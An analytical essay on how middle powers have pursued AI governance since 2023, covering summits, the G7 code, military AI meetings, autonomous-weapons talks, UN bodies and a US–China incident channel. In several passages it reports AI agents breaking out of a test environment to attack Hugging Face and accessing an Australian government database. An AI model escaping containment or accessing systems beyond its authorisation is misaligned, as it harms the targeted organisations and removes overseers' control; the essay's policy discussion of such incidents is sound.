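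Governments can also combine rules, as the EU does when a computing threshold triggers a duty to test. A badly set threshold then does limited harm. If it is too low, testers examine some harmless models, and if it is too high, the Commission can add the models the threshold missed. A badly set cap on training would either stop harmless work or let dangerous work continue. However, so many models already exceed the EU's threshold that regulators would need to raise it or accept quick checks for most of them, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

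## What middle-power diplomacy on AI has produced since 2023

Since 2023, middle powers have worked mainly for duties such as testing models and reporting accidents, which go out of date more slowly than most other rules. They have hosted summits, drafted principles for companies and armed forces, and pressed for talks at the United Nations. The only treaty from these years is the Council of Europe's convention, which one party had ratified by late October 2026. The other results are voluntary. Governments can agree on a voluntary text quickly if it commits them to little or if the countries it concerns most stay away, so speed alone is a poor measure of these results.

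### Summits at growing intervals

Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no duties, but other decisions made around the summit have lasted. Britain set up the institute that now tests models before release, several companies agreed to such tests, and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on AI risks. More than 100 experts wrote the report's second edition, which officials and advocates met to discuss in Ottawa in June 2026, according to BetaKit.

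The Seoul summit in May 2024 got more from companies. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Many published the promised documents, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody else could enforce them. Twenty-seven governments and the EU also said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. China attended but did not sign that statement, and no later summit has produced shared thresholds.

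At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement had too little on global governance and national security. At the New Delhi summit a year later, India focused on access to AI for developing countries. The United States and China both endorsed the resulting declaration of voluntary aims.

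| Summit | Months since the previous one | Changes of leading model in that time | Support for the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | – | – | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 6½ | 4 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 8½ | 5 | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 12 | 7 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
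| Geneva, June 2027 | 16 | 10 | To come | | |

The third column is based on the assumption that each leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, the recent median. If the best model's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about threefold between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and 16-fold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

The longer gaps are understandable, since 90 delegations take more organising than 28 and testing institutes can work together between summits. But the summits are now too rare to deal with individual incidents. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the New Delhi summit and 11 months before the one in Geneva, so governments that wanted to respond had to use other forums.

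### Japan's code of conduct

At their May 2023 summit, under Japan's presidency, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In the code, they ask companies to take eleven actions, including testing models throughout their life, looking for misuse after release, sharing information about incidents and protecting their systems against theft.

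The G7 code of conduct for AI developers took about five months to produce. The seven governments broadly agreed at the start, and none of them had to pass a law. Putting the code into practice took longer. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened a system for companies to report what they were doing. The first reports, from about 20 organisations, appeared that April, 18 months after the code. At the recent pace, the leading model would change about 11 times in 18 months.

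The frontier companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all took part in the process. However, participating companies describe their own practices, and no outside body verifies what they report. More than 50 countries have joined a supporters' group that Japan set up in 2024, but China has not. In September 2026 another group of leaders asked companies for several of the same things, which suggests that the voluntary code had not settled these issues.

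### Military AI and the shrinking list of signatories

The Netherlands and South Korea have led a separate series of meetings on military use of AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Governments met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that more than 60 governments endorsed the results of each of the first two meetings, but only 35 of the 85 at the third signed its declaration. The United States and China both supported the first text, but China declined the second and neither signed the third.

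The texts became more practical over time, which may explain some of the lost support. The 2026 document covers legal compliance, sustained human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. Ariga points to other causes. Governments fear accepting limits that their rivals ignore, and some hesitate to sign principles that could later conflict with their relations with Washington or Beijing.

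The same change happened at the UN, where the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution on military AI. It encouraged states to cooperate voluntarily and asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. In November 2024 a General Assembly committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against a similar text, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution could lead towards "a global governance regime". The United States also opposed a 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which the General Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9. France and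 Russia also voted against it, according to the UN.

Military adoption of AI is moving much faster than these meetings. REAIM's meetings have been 17 to 19 months apart, while Ariga reports that the US Department of War's 2026 strategy calls for deploying frontier models within 30 days of their public release.

Ariga wants middle powers to move this work into Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains. South Korea and the Netherlands belong to both groups. The United States needs its partners' minerals, chip factories and equipment, so those partners could make shared testing and incident reports a condition of joint projects. This leverage makes the proposal more promising than another declaration, but Washington leads Pax Silica and could refuse the conditions or look for other suppliers.

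### Autonomous weapons, from 2014 to 2028

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that failed to ban landmines in 1996, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Ariga notes that the CCW's expert group has still not agreed on a definition.

Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in November 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution. But the General Assembly cannot instruct the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus.

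In early October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

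The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed that experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The seven states' proposal had lost that word and a year in about six weeks.

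UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as his deadline for starting negotiations. The conference missed the deadline in either case. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the mandate a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument remained possible.

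The delay came from governments that did not want binding rules and had the power to block them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference's observers that "diplomats are very slow," but that seems too harsh on his own side, since the seven states had asked for only 25 days of talks.

In October 1995, CCW members prohibited lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had come into wide use. The United States had dropped its opposition shortly beforehand, so the consensus rule did not block the ban. The ban entered into force 33 months after it was adopted. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and it took as long, its first parties would be bound in August 2031.

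The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada did over landmines. Austria, which drafted the landmine treaty, is one of the seven states behind the new proposal, and 98 governments would be more than enough for a conference. The resulting treaty would probably not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, but it could still set a standard for its members' armed forces and arms exports, and it might be ready well before 2031.

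### The call of 21 September 2026

Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement during the UN's annual gathering of leaders in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and names the first 22 signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The statement appeared about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the leaders referred to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

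They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise and trusted evaluation available in all regions.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

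The first request has a gap because companies cannot make a test mandatory for one another. The signatories could do so, for example by making access to their markets conditional on testing, but the statement does not commit them to this. It also leaves the thresholds undefined and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). Guterres welcomed the statement.

The list of signatories is broad for a text produced so quickly. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, as did Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, and The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) also lists India, Japan and South Korea as absent. These absences matter for leverage as well as prestige. The Netherlands, home of the lithography-machine maker ASML, signed, but Japan and South Korea, natural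 partners of the other main Asian and European suppliers, did not. No signatory country is home to a company that has recently led Epoch's index.

Britain's absence is the hardest to explain, since it hosted the first summit and has the most experienced testing institute. Chatham House observes that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his own UN speech to commit the country to leading work on a global agreement. Two motives are possible, though neither is proven. Burnham may have wanted to keep that role for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when he plans to present the Manchester compact. Britain also depends on American goodwill for its testing. Washington lifted its brief block on the British institute's early access to American models only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

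### What followed the call

The Call remains open to other leaders, but the main follow-up has come through separate initiatives. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, and for developers to cut frontier models off from outside networks during early testing. CNA also reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Her president had signed the Call for new international machinery less than three weeks before.

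Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed coalitions of like-minded countries in a speech at Chatham House. He has also discussed an international technology stability board, according to the Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in April 2009, less than five months after their first summit on the financial crisis. That board has no treaty basis, and its members agree on standards for banks and apply them through national law. An AI version could start equally fast, though in 2009 the United States and China both wanted the new body.

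France, which had not signed the Call, produced its own text in November, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral endorsed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. But Macron got signatures from two of the companies that matter most, which Finland and Norway had not tried to do.

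Within two months, Finland and Norway, Canada, Britain and France had each started or promised initiatives with similar aims. Competition may speed them up, and a country that dislikes one initiative can join another. But a middle power has few experts on frontier AI to send to meetings, and companies can choose the least demanding forum. At the Ottawa meeting in June, which BetaKit attended, one policy adviser argued that Mark Carney's Davos speech on middle powers had led to little. Follow-up has increased since then, but no group has yet agreed on a test that all its members would require.

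### The United Nations: a slow start and a split vote

In September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

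The UN's main product so far is a scientific panel. Governments agreed to create it in September 2024 as part of a wider agreement on digital policy, but did not settle its terms until August 2025, in a General Assembly resolution. The UN's record of the resolution also includes a plan for a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. AP (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

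The panel took about 17 months to set up but then worked quickly. It had published a brief on how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face by the time leaders gathered in New York, about ten weeks after the attack. The signatories of the Call could draw on the same events. A body that already has members and a budget can respond within a release cycle or two, even if it took many cycles to create. However, the panel can only inform and has no right to inspect companies. Much of its information about the attack came from investigations that OpenAI and its chosen evaluators had already published.

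The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. eTrade for all lists the Dialogue's first two meetings as Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. That puts them about a year apart, roughly the same gap as between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

Governments disagreed over the panel and the dialogue in late November. Russia introduced a draft resolution supporting both in the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft also affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that it opposed monopolies by a few countries and corporations. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give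 42 abstentions. The Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

Few of the objections concerned AI itself. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against the draft. Mexico voted in favour, and so did Brazil and India, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed money to attend the next dialogue.

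The middle powers therefore split, nine months after almost all of them had supported the panel. They split partly over the text's sponsors, which were Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. But Brazil, India and Mexico also care more than Canada or Norway about access to the technology, and a coalition that wants their votes for safety rules will probably have to offer something on access. The leaders behind the September Call seem to have understood this, since they asked for scientific expertise in all regions.

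### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to enforceable international bans on certain uses or behaviours of AI. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. CeSIA, which criticised Macron's Paris Call, was among the organisers. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Prize-winning Filipino journalist who announced the campaign at the UN, now sits on the UN's scientific panel.

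By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list, and no forum had a mandate to negotiate a general one. The closest thing to a mandate concerned autonomous weapons, and the review conference had just removed the word "negotiate" from it. The September Call refers to capability thresholds but leaves them to a future institution.

The red lines campaign had given governments about 15 months to reach an agreement, one month more than Canada allowed for the landmine treaty. Canada's deadline worked, but Canada, as a government, could host the signing and invite only states that accepted the aim. Campaigners can propose a date, but none of the governments that like the idea of red lines has offered to host negotiations on the same terms.

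A treaty banning self-copying AI would also be harder to write than the one banning anti-personnel mines. Everyone knew what a mine was and could see that one had exploded, but a ban on self-copying AI needs a definition that testers can apply inside a laboratory. Most of the companies where self-copying might happen are in countries that would decline to join.

### The faster track between Washington and Beijing

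The United States and China moved much more quickly. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, talked for about eight hours in New York and discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents, The Tribune reports. Late on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what both sides would now call "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

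In November Trump and Xi met again in China. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their published accounts. The new version covers far more decisions, but outsiders have only Bessent's description of it.

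Moving quickly gave the governments with authority over nearly all leading AI companies a valuable way to talk in a crisis. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an official in Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. No agreement among middle powers could provide this channel, because they control neither side.

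But neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what it must tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union did not promise to report unexplained incidents involving a possible nuclear detonation until 1971. The AI channel has no such promise and no provision for checking what the other side reports.

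The US–China channel also leaves out countries that AI incidents may harm. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September, two days before the White House announcement, that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia is not part of the channel. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents addresses the same problem by requiring a state to notify any country that its accident may affect.

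An arrangement that depends on two leaders can also lapse quickly. American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed while Biden was in office. The military understanding is even more fragile because no document records its terms, so a later government could deny them. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding but warns that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

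Middle powers still have some opportunity to shape the undefined terms. The Tribune urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the definitions themselves. A draft definition needs no treaty, and the countries behind the September Call could write one with their testing institutes within months. They could then use it when reporting to one another and offer it to the United States and China. India, which belongs to Pax Silica but has not joined the Call or China's AI organisation, would have to decide whether to work on it with them.
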